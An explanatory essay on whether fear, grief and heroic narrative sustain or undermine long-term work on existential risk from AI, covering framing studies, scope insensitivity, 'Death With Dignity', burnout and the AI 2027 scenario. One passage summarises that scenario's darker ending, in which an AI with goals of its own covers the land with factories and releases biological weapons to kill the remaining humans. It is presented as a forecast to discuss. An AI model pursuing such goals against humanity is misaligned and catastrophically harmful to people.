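# Does Dramatic Framing Help or Harm Sustained Work on Existential Risk?

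## What the disagreement is about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The most discussed examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A small field of researchers, campaigners and policy staff works to reduce these risks, and its members disagree about how to present the danger to the public, to possible recruits and to themselves. Some think that fear, grief and a sense of taking part in a great story keep people working on problems where results may not show for decades. Others think these feelings exhaust people, distort their judgement and attract newcomers who want the drama more than the work.

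Most of the current dispute concerns AI, and much of it takes place among a few overlapping groups. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. It has turned increasingly towards AI, and critics think this distracts from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination, as Scientific American noted in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Another is LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and wrote the much-disputed 2022 post "Death With Dignity", also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI began in 2000 to speed up smarter-than-human AI, but soon turned to making it safe. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort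 into warning the public that the default outcome is extinction. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky.

### Gravity and drama

How grave a risk is and how dramatically someone describes it are separate matters. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures gravity by scope (how many people a risk threatens), severity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. Existential risks have the greatest severity and the widest scope, since they affect all or nearly all future generations. Bostrom includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

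Bostrom then calculates that if Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, extinction would forfeit at least ten million billion lives of normal length. Lowering its probability by a millionth of one percentage point is therefore worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Few claims are graver, yet the calculation contains no scene or hero. A local reporter, by contrast, can dramatize something as minor as a loose dog.

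"Alarmist" is an ambiguous charge. A critic may mean that the danger from AI is smaller than the speaker claims, or may accept the estimate but object that presenting it this way harms how people respond. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) quotes the passage in a fundraising appeal and keeps the lines that follow, including "We are not exaggerating for effect." Someone who thinks the prediction is false should argue about the evidence on AI. Whether the passage keeps people working is a separate question, and it might not, even if every word is true.

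Some facts, such as a likely extinction, are frightening however drily they are reported, so framing cannot be fully separated from content. But speakers differ in how much drama they add. The useful comparison is therefore between two presentations of the same claim, rather than between a frightening presentation and silence.

Communication researchers call the choice between such accounts framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes, its morality or its remedy. He illustrates it with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the experimenters described one programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three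 chance of saving everyone. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% preferred it.

The options in that experiment are numerically equivalent, which is rare outside a laboratory. De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that scholars share no single definition of framing. This dispute requires the narrow definition, in which the facts stay the same and only emphasis and tone change, because if one group of readers also learns something the other doesn't, the extra information may explain any difference between them.

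Dramatic framing means presenting a risk so as to arouse strong emotion, through vivid scenes, a story with heroes and stakes, or language of doom. A fear appeal is a more specific kind of message that describes a threat in order to move people to act against it. It normally pairs the threat with a recommended action, and its effect depends heavily on efficacy, which is people's belief that the action works and that they can carry it out. A poster about lung cancer with a helpline number for quitting smoking has both parts. A story in which AI kills everyone may have only the threat, in which case the large body of research on fear appeals in health applies to it less directly.

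### One claim told four ways

The claim that AI may cause human extinction can be expressed as a probability. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the answers of the 1,321 who responded to this wording had a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and a range from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, which probably reflects what people had already written. A number like this stirs little feeling and suggests no remedy, but it still depends on framing. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey that seemingly unimportant choices of wording change the answers, which is why it keeps asking the question in several versions.

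The claim can also be told as a vivid scene, with a date and a weapon. *AI 2027* is an online scenario with two endings. In the darker one, an AI system named Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels until the remaining humans get in its way, and in mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities. *AI 2027* tries to be concrete where most talk of the future is vague, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy, not exhortation. Vivid writing need not aim to stir emotion, though it may do so anyway. Detail also gives critics something specific to dispute, which a bare figure of 10% does not. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that this scene gives the powers of advanced technology to only one side, and argues that if the defenders had them too, killing everyone by disease would be far from certain.

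Dramatic framing can cast the listener as a hero. A recruiter might say that a few companies are racing to build a machine that will kill everyone, that almost nobody is trying to stop them, and that you could be the one who does. People concerned with existential risk call this attitude "heroic responsibility". In *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, a writer who works on AI danger rejects it as delusional, because averting disaster will take many people doing small parts, and they may still fail.

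The claim can also be presented as a practical problem with a next step. MIRI's governance researchers have drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), on the premise that avoiding extinction requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. The questions MIRI lists for its next round of work are narrower: what governments could do today at each level of political will, which laws the monitoring of AI chips would require, and what would make verification of chip use tamper-proof. The danger is as large as in the scene with the biological weapons, but this framing directs the reader's attention to chips and laws.

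Entman stresses that what a frame omits also shapes its effect, and each of these tellings omits something a listener might want. The number leaves out what to do about the risk. The scene shows only one of many possible futures, the call to heroes leaves out how little difference a single recruit is likely to make, and a treaty draft doesn't describe what extinction would be like.

Real texts that differ in tone also usually differ in content. MIRI (2026), in a blog post, writes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". This is flatter than the book's sentence about everyone on Earth dying, but it is also a weaker claim, since a likely outcome is not certain and a catastrophe might leave survivors. If readers of the two versions behaved differently, nobody could tell whether the tone or the content was the cause.

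### Three audiences and five outcomes

People who work on a risk frame it for themselves before they frame it for anyone else. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), Yudkowsky recounts that journalists ask how he copes with the end of the world, and that he usually credits "a great distaste for drama" and remembering that the end of the world is not about him. He tells the public that everyone is going to die, but declines the tragic role that seems to come with that claim. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the piece, replied that he had noticed himself veering towards melodrama about existential risk and had found it helpful to hear that he could choose not to. He still considered himself fairly dramatic by the community's standards.

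Possible recruits are people, such as students, engineers and civil servants, who might spend some part of their careers on the problem. The public is everyone else, whose role is mostly to vote, answer polls and occasionally press a politician. A book or a talk reaches all of these people at once, and they respond differently. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares presented the book's argument and Kestin, a physicist, questioned him on it. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to establish that experts tend to lower their estimates, but the newcomers' response does not represent the whole audience's.

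Success can also mean at least five things. Someone watches an interview with Soares (attention), comes to think extinction is likely (belief), tells a pollster they would change careers over it (stated intention), gives up a salary to retrain (costly action), and is still doing useful research ten years later (years of effective work). People drop out at every step. A framing that gets many people through an early step may have no effect on the later ones, or may make them harder.

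In an example from climate research, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort on a tedious task. Participants in the task screened numbers for an even first digit and an odd second digit, and each page they finished, up to eight, paid for a real tree. The intervention designed to induce negative emotion raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other, but it also appeared to reduce the number of trees.

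A study that measured only sharing would have found the gloomy message most effective. The tree-planting result calls for caution because the interventions that seemed to reduce planting also took the longest, and participants may have run out of time or patience. Some of the negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time spent. But planting the trees took only a few minutes of tedious effort, which is very different from a decade of work.

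Most evidence about AI messages does not cover what people do after hearing them. At Harvard, Kestin and Soares matched before-and-after answers from 89 people and found that the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but they did not measure what anyone did next. In a July 2023 poll that they cite, 70% of American voters endorsed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, but very few of those voters can have gone to work on it. By the end of 2025, interviews with MIRI's leaders had drawn millions of views, and members of Congress had told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking, yet MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

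### Three claims and what could test them

People disagree about whether dramatic framing sustains effort, whether it harms judgement and stamina, and whether it attracts the wrong people. All three could be true. A sense of mission might keep experienced people working, while the same story, told to undergraduates, attracts many who leave the field within a year.

The claim that drama sustains effort is about whether people keep working over years, so the best evidence would come from studies that follow people for that long and record both how they saw the danger and whether they kept working. Testimony can suggest why a story helps someone, but it comes mostly from those who stayed, because people who quit rarely write about it. Experiments on messages can isolate cause and effect far better than long-term studies or testimony, but they typically end within the hour, or at best within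 weeks.

Claims that dramatic framing harms stamina need different evidence from claims that it harms judgement. Surveys of people in the field can show whether alarm and burnout (lasting exhaustion from work) occur together, but not easily which came first, since an exhausted person may start to see the world as doomed. Harm to judgement is harder to study because it requires comparing decisions or forecasts with what later happened, and most of the relevant events for AI have not happened yet. Nuclear weapons are a better test because scientists and campaigners have been issuing dramatic warnings about them since 1945, long enough for historians to check what the warnings achieved and where they misled people.

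The claim about the wrong people concerns a selection effect, a change in who takes part rather than in how any one person thinks. An experiment that pays a fixed group of participants to read a message cannot detect this effect, because the message has no influence on who is in the group. The Harvard audience, however, chose to attend a talk with a provocative title. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate of the risk was around 50%, against 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. Part of that gap comes from the question, which told the Harvard audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and part from the years between the surveys. But some of it surely arose because the title attracted people who already thought the risk was high.

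To test the claim properly, researchers would need records of what first drew people into the field and what they did once there. Even those records could be hard to interpret. Suppose recruits drawn in by stories of doom tend to leave after two years. The alarm may have worn them out, in which case a calmer tone would have kept them, or it may have attracted people who never stay anywhere for long, in which case a calmer tone would have brought in different people.

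## The argument that emotion and story keep people working

The argument starts from the observation that people react too weakly to existential risks, because feelings barely grow with the number of lives at stake. Preventing a catastrophe also brings little visible reward, because success means that nothing happens, and someone who works on AI risk for twenty years may never find out whether the work mattered. A calculation like Bostrom's can persuade people that the problem is important, but something else has to keep them working on it from day to day. Defenders of emotion and story think that grief, fear, a part in a great struggle, or the company of others who feel the same way can do this.

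### Large numbers and small feelings

Psychologists use the term "scope insensitivity" for the failure of people's concern to keep pace with the numbers at stake. The classic demonstration is a 1991 survey, described in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), in which shoppers at two malls in Georgia said how much they would pay for wire nets to keep migratory waterfowl out of open oil ponds. About 400 people completed each of three versions, which gave the number of birds at stake as 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, according to Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity*, so the average was only a tenth higher for a hundred times as many birds.

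Yudkowsky offers two explanations. People may picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how that image makes them feel, regardless of how many birds there are. Or they may be paying for the satisfaction of having done their duty, in which case the amount depends on their income and temperament.

The study has weaknesses. Exxon commissioned it after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected damage claims based on such surveys, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company had no influence on the design. The researchers excluded 29% of the answers about birds, mostly because people gave no number or entered zero as a protest. Limited budgets may also explain part of the result, since a household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds can't pay $8,000 to save 200,000.

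In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 for each of 12 flood projects, so that household budgets would not limit their answers. Participants gave an average of £13,175 to save one British life, £2,972 per life to save five and £721 per life to save 32. The total therefore rose from about £13,000 to about £23,000 for 32 times as many people, and only two or three participants gave the full £100,000 for any of these group sizes. When the same people then read headlines in a brain scanner, their neural responses to possible losses of lottery credits grew with the amount, but their responses to British people in danger shrank as the number of people rose. The sample is small, though the spending pattern agrees with the older work.

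Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found in *Compassion Fade* that compassion may begin to decline with the second endangered life, and that describing several lives more as a single unit could reverse the decline. This gives some support to storytelling, since a story can present eight billion people as one character, humanity. But these studies are about sympathy and charitable giving, and a feeling that leads to a larger donation may not last until the following week.

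### Feelings that fit the facts

Yudkowsky's essay *Feeling Rational* (April 2007) argued against the assumption, sometimes made by outsiders, that rationalists want to do without emotion. According to LessWrong's summary, the essay holds that strong emotions can be rational, provided that they don't change what someone believes about events the emotions can't influence. *Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a reply, quotes his test, in which someone brings an iron towards your face. Your fear is a mistake if you wrongly believe that the iron is hot, and your calm is a mistake if you wrongly believe that it is cool. By the same test, anyone with good grounds to think that AI will probably kill everyone also has good grounds for fear and grief.

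That makes the emotion appropriate, but not necessarily useful. A commenter on *Feeling Rational* pointed out that strong emotions fade and that people often regret what they did while feeling them. Someone might feel an appropriate level of terror for a month, quit a good job, and then need another reason to carry on once the terror fades.

In his 2008 essay "Something to Protect", Yudkowsky argues that people sustain the effort to get good at reasoning when they care about something more than they care about being rational. He observes that American comic-book heroes usually acquire their powers and then look for a use for them, whereas in much Japanese fiction the hero first has someone to protect and becomes powerful because of it. The motive he describes is love, or at least attachment. A parent who learns to read medical papers because a child is ill may also be frightened, but would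 presumably keep reading when the fear eases.

In *On caring* (2014), Soares imagines a student, Daniel, who would happily spend three minutes or $3 on washing the oil off one bird. Daniel multiplies this by the thousands of birds in an actual spill and realizes, with growing horror, that saving them is worth at least two months' work or $50,000 to him. Then he remembers war, hunger and the future of humanity. Soares writes that nobody can feel all this, because a person's internal "care-o-meter" can handle only about 150 people, and saving the world would feel about as good as saving one life. He advises people to stop trusting the meter and act on the multiplication, much as a brave person acts in spite of being afraid.

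This complicates the use of scope insensitivity as an argument for drama. If feelings can't grow to match the stakes, a speaker can try to strengthen them with a vivid scene, or the listener can learn to act without them, and the experiments don't favour either approach. Even Soares keeps some role for emotion. He thinks people need a kind of desperation as well as a desire to change the world. It comes from realising that they would devote their lives to the world's hundredth biggest problem but can't, because 99 bigger ones come first. *On 'On Caring'*, an admiring reply, calls Soares's essay a moving appeal but doesn't share many of the intuitions behind it.

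### Death With Dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong. He begins by declaring that humanity will not solve, or even try very hard to solve, the alignment problem, which is the problem of building powerful AI that reliably does what its makers want. Much of the post is about how to keep working if you share this despair, though readers mostly remember the despair itself.

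Yudkowsky argues that people who expect to fail find it hard to keep trying. If the chance of survival is tiny, doubling it takes it, as he puts it, from 0% to 0%. He therefore proposes that people stop hoping for survival, which they probably won't get, and make it their emotional goal to help humanity "die with dignity", which they can do a little more of each day. He measures dignity in log odds of survival.

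If p is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds in bits are log2(p/(1 − p)). Doubling the odds adds one bit. Going from 1% to 2% raises the log odds from about −6.6 to about −5.6, and going from 50% to 67% raises them from 0 to about 1, so both steps gain about one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
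| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 67% | 17 | 1.0 |
| 95% to 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Yudkowsky refers to a "logistic success curve", which plots probability against log odds. The curve is a stretched S, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. He thought that humanity was far out on the lower flat part, where even excellent work hardly raises the probability. Such work still raises the log odds, however, and the person who did it can feel that they made progress.

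*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short restatement of the post, gives three ways to escape paralysis. People can change their psychology so that long odds don't discourage them, which is ideal but very hard. They can give themselves hope by persuading themselves that success is likely. Or they can change their goal. Adopting a slightly different goal does less damage than adopting a false belief, because people draw further conclusions from the false belief and end up making bad predictions about AI and silly decisions.

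The post discusses this danger at length. Yudkowsky describes people who say "if that's true, we're doomed anyway, so I may as well assume it isn't", and who then say it again about the next piece of bad news. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with an independent one in ten chance of being right, is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He also expects dignity to keep desperate people from lying or doing something worse for the cause, because a person who doesn't expect to save the world can't use saving it as an excuse for abandoning their ethics.

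Log odds can mislead as a measure of value when a plan is a gamble, as one commenter on LessWrong pointed out. Suppose that a plan has an even chance of leaving humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55%, which is better than a certain 0.5%. But the gamble's average log odds are about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the certain 0.5%, so someone who maximised average dignity, measured in log odds, would pick the plan that is more likely to kill everyone. The problem doesn't arise when people compare plans whose effects they know, since a higher probability always means higher log odds. Nobody knows the effects of plans about AI that precisely, so it is safer to use bits for morale and ordinary probabilities for decisions.

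Yudkowsky doesn't seem to run on bits alone either. He writes in the post that he fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely and the curve was steep, that he burned himself out to some degree by doing so, and that he was now trying a little less hard. That makes sense if what drove him was the probability he could add. A bit was worth 17 percentage points then and almost nothing in 2022, and he slowed down. (He was also tired, so this is not a clean test.)

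The post's April Fool's Day date caused much confusion. Near the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is a joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" before suggesting that readers decide which world to live in by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares had approved, that only this answer and the title were jokes. MIRI had no new strategy, had not given up, and did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. The pessimism and the advice were sincere, and Yudkowsky had used the same phrase in a discussion that MIRI published the previous November. Not all of his colleagues were as gloomy. In a survey about a year earlier, five MIRI researchers put the chance of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

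The frame also appears at the Secular Solstice, a midwinter gathering where rationalists and their friends sing and listen to speeches. The programme typically moves from cheerful material into darkness and then back towards hope, so that people can grieve together over what may happen and resolve to prevent it. In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for the Solstice, Speyer quotes Yudkowsky's post at length. He compares despair to underflow, a computing error in which a computer rounds a very small number to zero. Programmers avoid it by storing the number's logarithm instead. Speyer suggests that people may experience something similar emotionally, so that a small chance of survival feels like none, and that counting in log odds might help.

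Speyer is far from sure that it does. He tells the audience that he has thought about the idea for some time without knowing how far he endorses it, and he offers it as "an option". A lone reader of the original post had to decide what to do with despair, while Speyer's audience heard the idea from someone who shared their doubts, among people who had come to think about the same thing. That company may be what helps them, whatever they think of the logarithms.

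### Playing to your outs

Within days of the post, Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, objected to the frame as a motivational tool. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched the web for it, the first results were about terminally ill patients who had stopped fighting and chosen to end their lives.

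His replacement comes from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, where an "out" is a draw that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. A good player works out which draws could still win the game, even if they are unlikely, and plays to be ready for one. Ladish thinks this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, described as "playing" instead of "dying". He adds that hope helps him get up in the morning, and that he can enjoy imagining a glorious future while knowing that it probably won't arrive.

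Ladish reports a conversation with a leading alignment researcher who had become less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. This is one anecdote, and Ladish says he is unsure how large the effect is. The commenter whose reply to the original post drew the most attention made much the same point more rudely, saying they would not fight nearly as hard for dignity as for a future they wanted. Another commenter wrote that the post had brought them to tears.

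Commenters replying to Ladish objected that the card game is a weak analogy because a *Magic* player can often work out what the outs are, while nobody can do that for AI. Someone who mistakes a bad plan for the only out may ruin other chances they never noticed. For example, a drastic scheme to buy time can look reasonable to someone who tacitly assumes no one else will ever think of anything better. Another commenter pictured a hundred people playing to their own outs, often at cross-purposes. Ladish replied that too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all, which worried him more than the dangerous plans did.

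One defence of dignity in the same discussion deserves more attention than it got. When every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at about zero, people can't choose between plans by comparing their odds, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. If so, the frame helps people choose a plan as well as keep working. Psychologists could test this by checking whether people who rank plans by dignity do better than people who rank them by chance of success, but the commenters had only their own impressions to go on.

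Ladish was very confident that the dignity frame was bad for him, but not very confident that his own frame would suit people in general. A colleague of Yudkowsky's similarly advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever one worked. That advice is sensible for an individual, but it is less help to someone writing a book or a speech, who has to choose one set of words for everybody.

### Detaching the grim-o-meter

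Ladish mentions in passing that he has "detached" his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping. The idea comes from Soares, who wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt* in the mid-2010s. Soares wants to help readers build a better future "without falling apart in the process". He hopes to replace guilt entirely with intrinsic motivation, so that people work on something because they want it to happen.

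Soares thinks guilt can be useful because it can deter people from breaking their own resolutions. But a deterrent works best when people seldom have to suffer it, and someone who feels guilty every evening is suffering it repeatedly without behaving any differently. Soares suggests treating a lapse as a scientist would treat a surprising result, by working out what caused it and changing the routine.

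"Detach the grim-o-meter", an essay in the series, applies this to gloom. Many people think they ought to grow grimmer as they learn how much trouble the world is in, the way a film detective does when a kidnapped child is in more danger. Soares writes that a person's grimness has perhaps a dozen settings at most. If it tracked the state of the world, it would stay at the maximum for life or jump about in response to distant events unrelated to the day's work. He recommends getting grim when the task at hand is hard and relaxing when possible.

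Yudkowsky's frame ties emotion to small gains in a losing battle, while Ladish's ties it to the possibility of winning. Soares leaves people free to care as much as they like about the outcome, but tells them not to let it determine their mood. He is also openly hostile to story, calling the detective's attitude "narrative thinking" and reminding readers that they aren't in a narrative.

This approach still relies on strong emotion. The essays in *Replacing Guilt* include "See the dark world", "Desperation", "Recklessness" and "Defiance". Soares wants people to look directly at how bad things are, draw a cold resolve from it, and then go on a picnic if they have a free afternoon. His readers feel the strong emotion in doses, when they choose to, which may be why he expects it to last.

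### Whether the argument supports fear

One advantage fear has over sympathy is that it doesn't depend on large numbers. If AI kills everyone, it kills you and your children, so you can care about it without calculating how many other people would die. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that the thought of dying soon along with family and friends was more motivating than the usual altruistic calculations, and might be enough to make them leave a well-paid job. Fear probably does motivate some people this way, at least at first.

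Fear may, however, make people worse at judging scale. *Frozen by stress* (2019) reports that stress makes people more scope-insensitive, and describes earlier research in which reminders of death had the same effect. It also describes an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich, who found that people offered similar sums to save one panda or four when the pandas were presented in an emotionally rich way. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) describes emotion as something like an on/off switch, which images and narratives can flip but numbers mostly can't. A frightening story may therefore get someone to start work on AI risk but worsen their scope insensitivity instead of curing it, leaving them less able to tell which projects matter.

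The writers who have thought hardest about motivation in this field don't recommend relying on fear every day either. Yudkowsky warns in his post that people don't become more reasonable or more careful when they are scared. When his imaginary reader asks about running through the streets and wailing, he suggests breaking down in private or with a trusted friend, because public hysterics would associate the danger with people who can't control themselves. Ladish relies on hope and Soares on resolve. They all assume that prolonged alarm wears people out, and they mostly offer something to care about and a way of noticing progress instead.

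Even that may overstate the role of emotion. Dam inspectors also spend their careers preventing disasters that nobody will ever see, and a salary, professional pride and colleagues they like presumably keep most of them going. Many AI risk researchers, unlike the inspectors, don't know whether any available method will succeed, so they can't take the same comfort in doing the job properly. Something must keep them going, but showing that it must be a great story requires evidence that ordinary motives are too weak, and the essays on LessWrong contain very little.

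Fear also rises and falls with people's estimates of the danger, which can change quickly. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Nobody should stay frightened of a danger they no longer believe in, and if Garriga-Alonso is right about the methods, leaving was reasonable. But a 5% chance of extinction is still an enormous risk by Bostrom's arithmetic, and halving it would gain about as many bits as raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2%. Someone working mainly out of terror might well feel that the emergency was over.

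## The argument that alarm exhausts people and distorts their judgement

Someone whose terror fades may leave the field. Critics of alarm worry more about the people who stay frightened, whom they expect to make poor decisions and then burn out.

### A house sinking into quicksand

In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine, who joined the rationalist community in 2011, argues that for about two decades people worried about AI have followed one strategy, frightening others into action. That action is usually giving money or helping to frighten more people, and only sometimes taking up alignment research.

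Alarm makes sense in a burning house, where everyone has to act at once. Valentine thinks it makes much less sense in a house that is sinking into quicksand over decades. The quicksand may also kill the people inside, but they can't sustain a fight-or-flight response for that long. Unless someone soon finds a plausible way out, alarm leaves them exhausted and scared, and in the same danger as before.

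He adds that people burn out when a problem feels dire and nothing they do seems to affect it. A commenter under the post similarly wrote that burnout comes less from long hours than from effort that never leads to anything a person can enjoy. If so, alarm should do the most damage to the people who can do the least about the danger, and a frightening message should exhaust fewer people if it comes with a concrete task.

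Valentine gives no figures for burnout. His evidence is what he has seen among colleagues over the years and some experience of his own. Others in the same community report something different. Another commenter wrote that he had been working about as hard as he knew how since around 2015, and would work about as hard if he expected advanced AI five years sooner or 15 years later. He had gone through bad spells but blamed them on his workplace and his own psychological mistakes.

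### Sprinting and pacing

Exhaustion might reduce a researcher's total output. In an invented example, a frightened researcher produces 1.3 times the normal output each year for two years, then burns out and never returns. A calmer colleague produces 0.9 times the normal output each year for ten years. The frightened researcher contributes 2.6 person-years of work and the calmer one 9. But if advanced AI arrives in two years and nothing done after that matters, the frightened researcher contributes more, with 2.6 person-years against 1.8.

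| Pace | Output if only the next 2 years count | Output if all 10 years count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 for 2 years, then nothing | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 for 2 years, a year off, then 0.9 for 7 years | 2.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.9 for 10 years | 1.8 | 9.0 |

The best pace therefore depends on how much time you think is left. If burnout is permanent, sprinting has the higher expected output only if you are at least about 89% sure of the two-year deadline. If people recover after a year off, an 11% chance of that deadline is enough. Arguments about pace rarely mention whether people recover from burnout, even though it matters a great deal.

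The example also assumes that fear makes people more productive at first, but it may only make them work longer hours. One commenter on Valentine's post claimed that people "get dumb fast after hour 40" of a working week, and that longer weeks help for about 12 weeks before they backfire. Another was sceptical, having worked such weeks for far longer, and asked for a proper review of the research.

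A third commenter proposed relaxing now and sprinting as the end gets near, and called sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 "exactly the wrong policy". The commenter made an exception for anyone who thought the end was less than two years away. More people may now think so. In November 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* announced that it expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its arrival roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI.

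Anyone who accepts that forecast has a better case for sprinting than Valentine's readers had in 2025. But the forecast doesn't set a deadline for every kind of work. The team also wants an international agreement on AI, and people who negotiate and enforce agreements have to be able to keep working for years.

### Judging a risk by how it feels

The claim about judgement rests on several mechanisms that psychologists have studied in other settings. One is the affect heuristic, in which people judge the risks and benefits of something by how they feel about it overall. In the classic experiment, which Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and two colleagues published in 2000, people read short texts about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. Those who read that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, although the text didn't mention risk, and those who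 read that it had large risks tended to rate its benefits lower. In a companion experiment, people under time pressure linked high risk with low benefit more strongly.

In the same way, a reader horrified by a story in which AI kills everyone may come to believe that AI will do little for medicine, or that every safety method from an AI company is worthless. Neither follows from the story. A technology can be both extremely dangerous and extremely useful, and companies race to build AI in large part because it is useful. A safety researcher who judges all these questions by one bad feeling could easily overlook a technique that works.

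But the heuristic works in both directions, and someone may underrate a chatbot's dangers just because they love using it. The experiment is therefore evidence against letting any strong feeling, not just fear, replace an estimate. It also tested quick ratings after a short text, and someone who has spent ten years on the subject may rely less on feelings.

### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

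Adding events to a story can't make it more probable, because the original events all still have to happen. If a scenario has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous steps have, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸). Yet added detail often makes a story feel more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

In a classic 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, 85% of one group of students judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. The researchers also tested people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would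 suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the combined event could only be less likely. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made it easier to imagine.

*AI 2027* is a long chain of such steps. China steals an American company's AI, the AI develops goals of its own, a committee votes to keep racing, and further steps lead to the biological weapons. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team chose a concrete scenario because it gives critics something to dispute, helps people who agree with it set priorities, and feels "more pressing or real" to a wide audience than an abstract argument does. The blogger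 Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

That last reason should worry anyone who has read about the Linda problem. Lifland concedes that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. For example, the team had to give its fictional AIs a particular goal, and he recalls giving that exact goal a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

He also has a good defence. Suppose something bizarre has a 3% chance of happening each month. A forecaster who always writes down the most likely event will include nothing bizarre, although the chance of at least one bizarre event in two years is about 52%. A cautious story can therefore be less realistic overall than one with some strange turns, even though each particular turn is improbable.

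Disaster can also be more likely than any single path to it. If three independent routes each had a 17% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 43%. A critic who shows that one eight-step story is unlikely therefore hasn't shown that disaster is unlikely.

Many readers of *AI 2027* remembered the year in its title. The scenario now carries a note, added in November 2025, explaining that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had explained this at publication in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He told readers to think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and admitted that moving the story to match the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's later median would have been annoying. Lifland told AXRP that readers fixed on the date more than the team had anticipated, though he thought many had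 moved in the right direction, towards taking an early arrival seriously.

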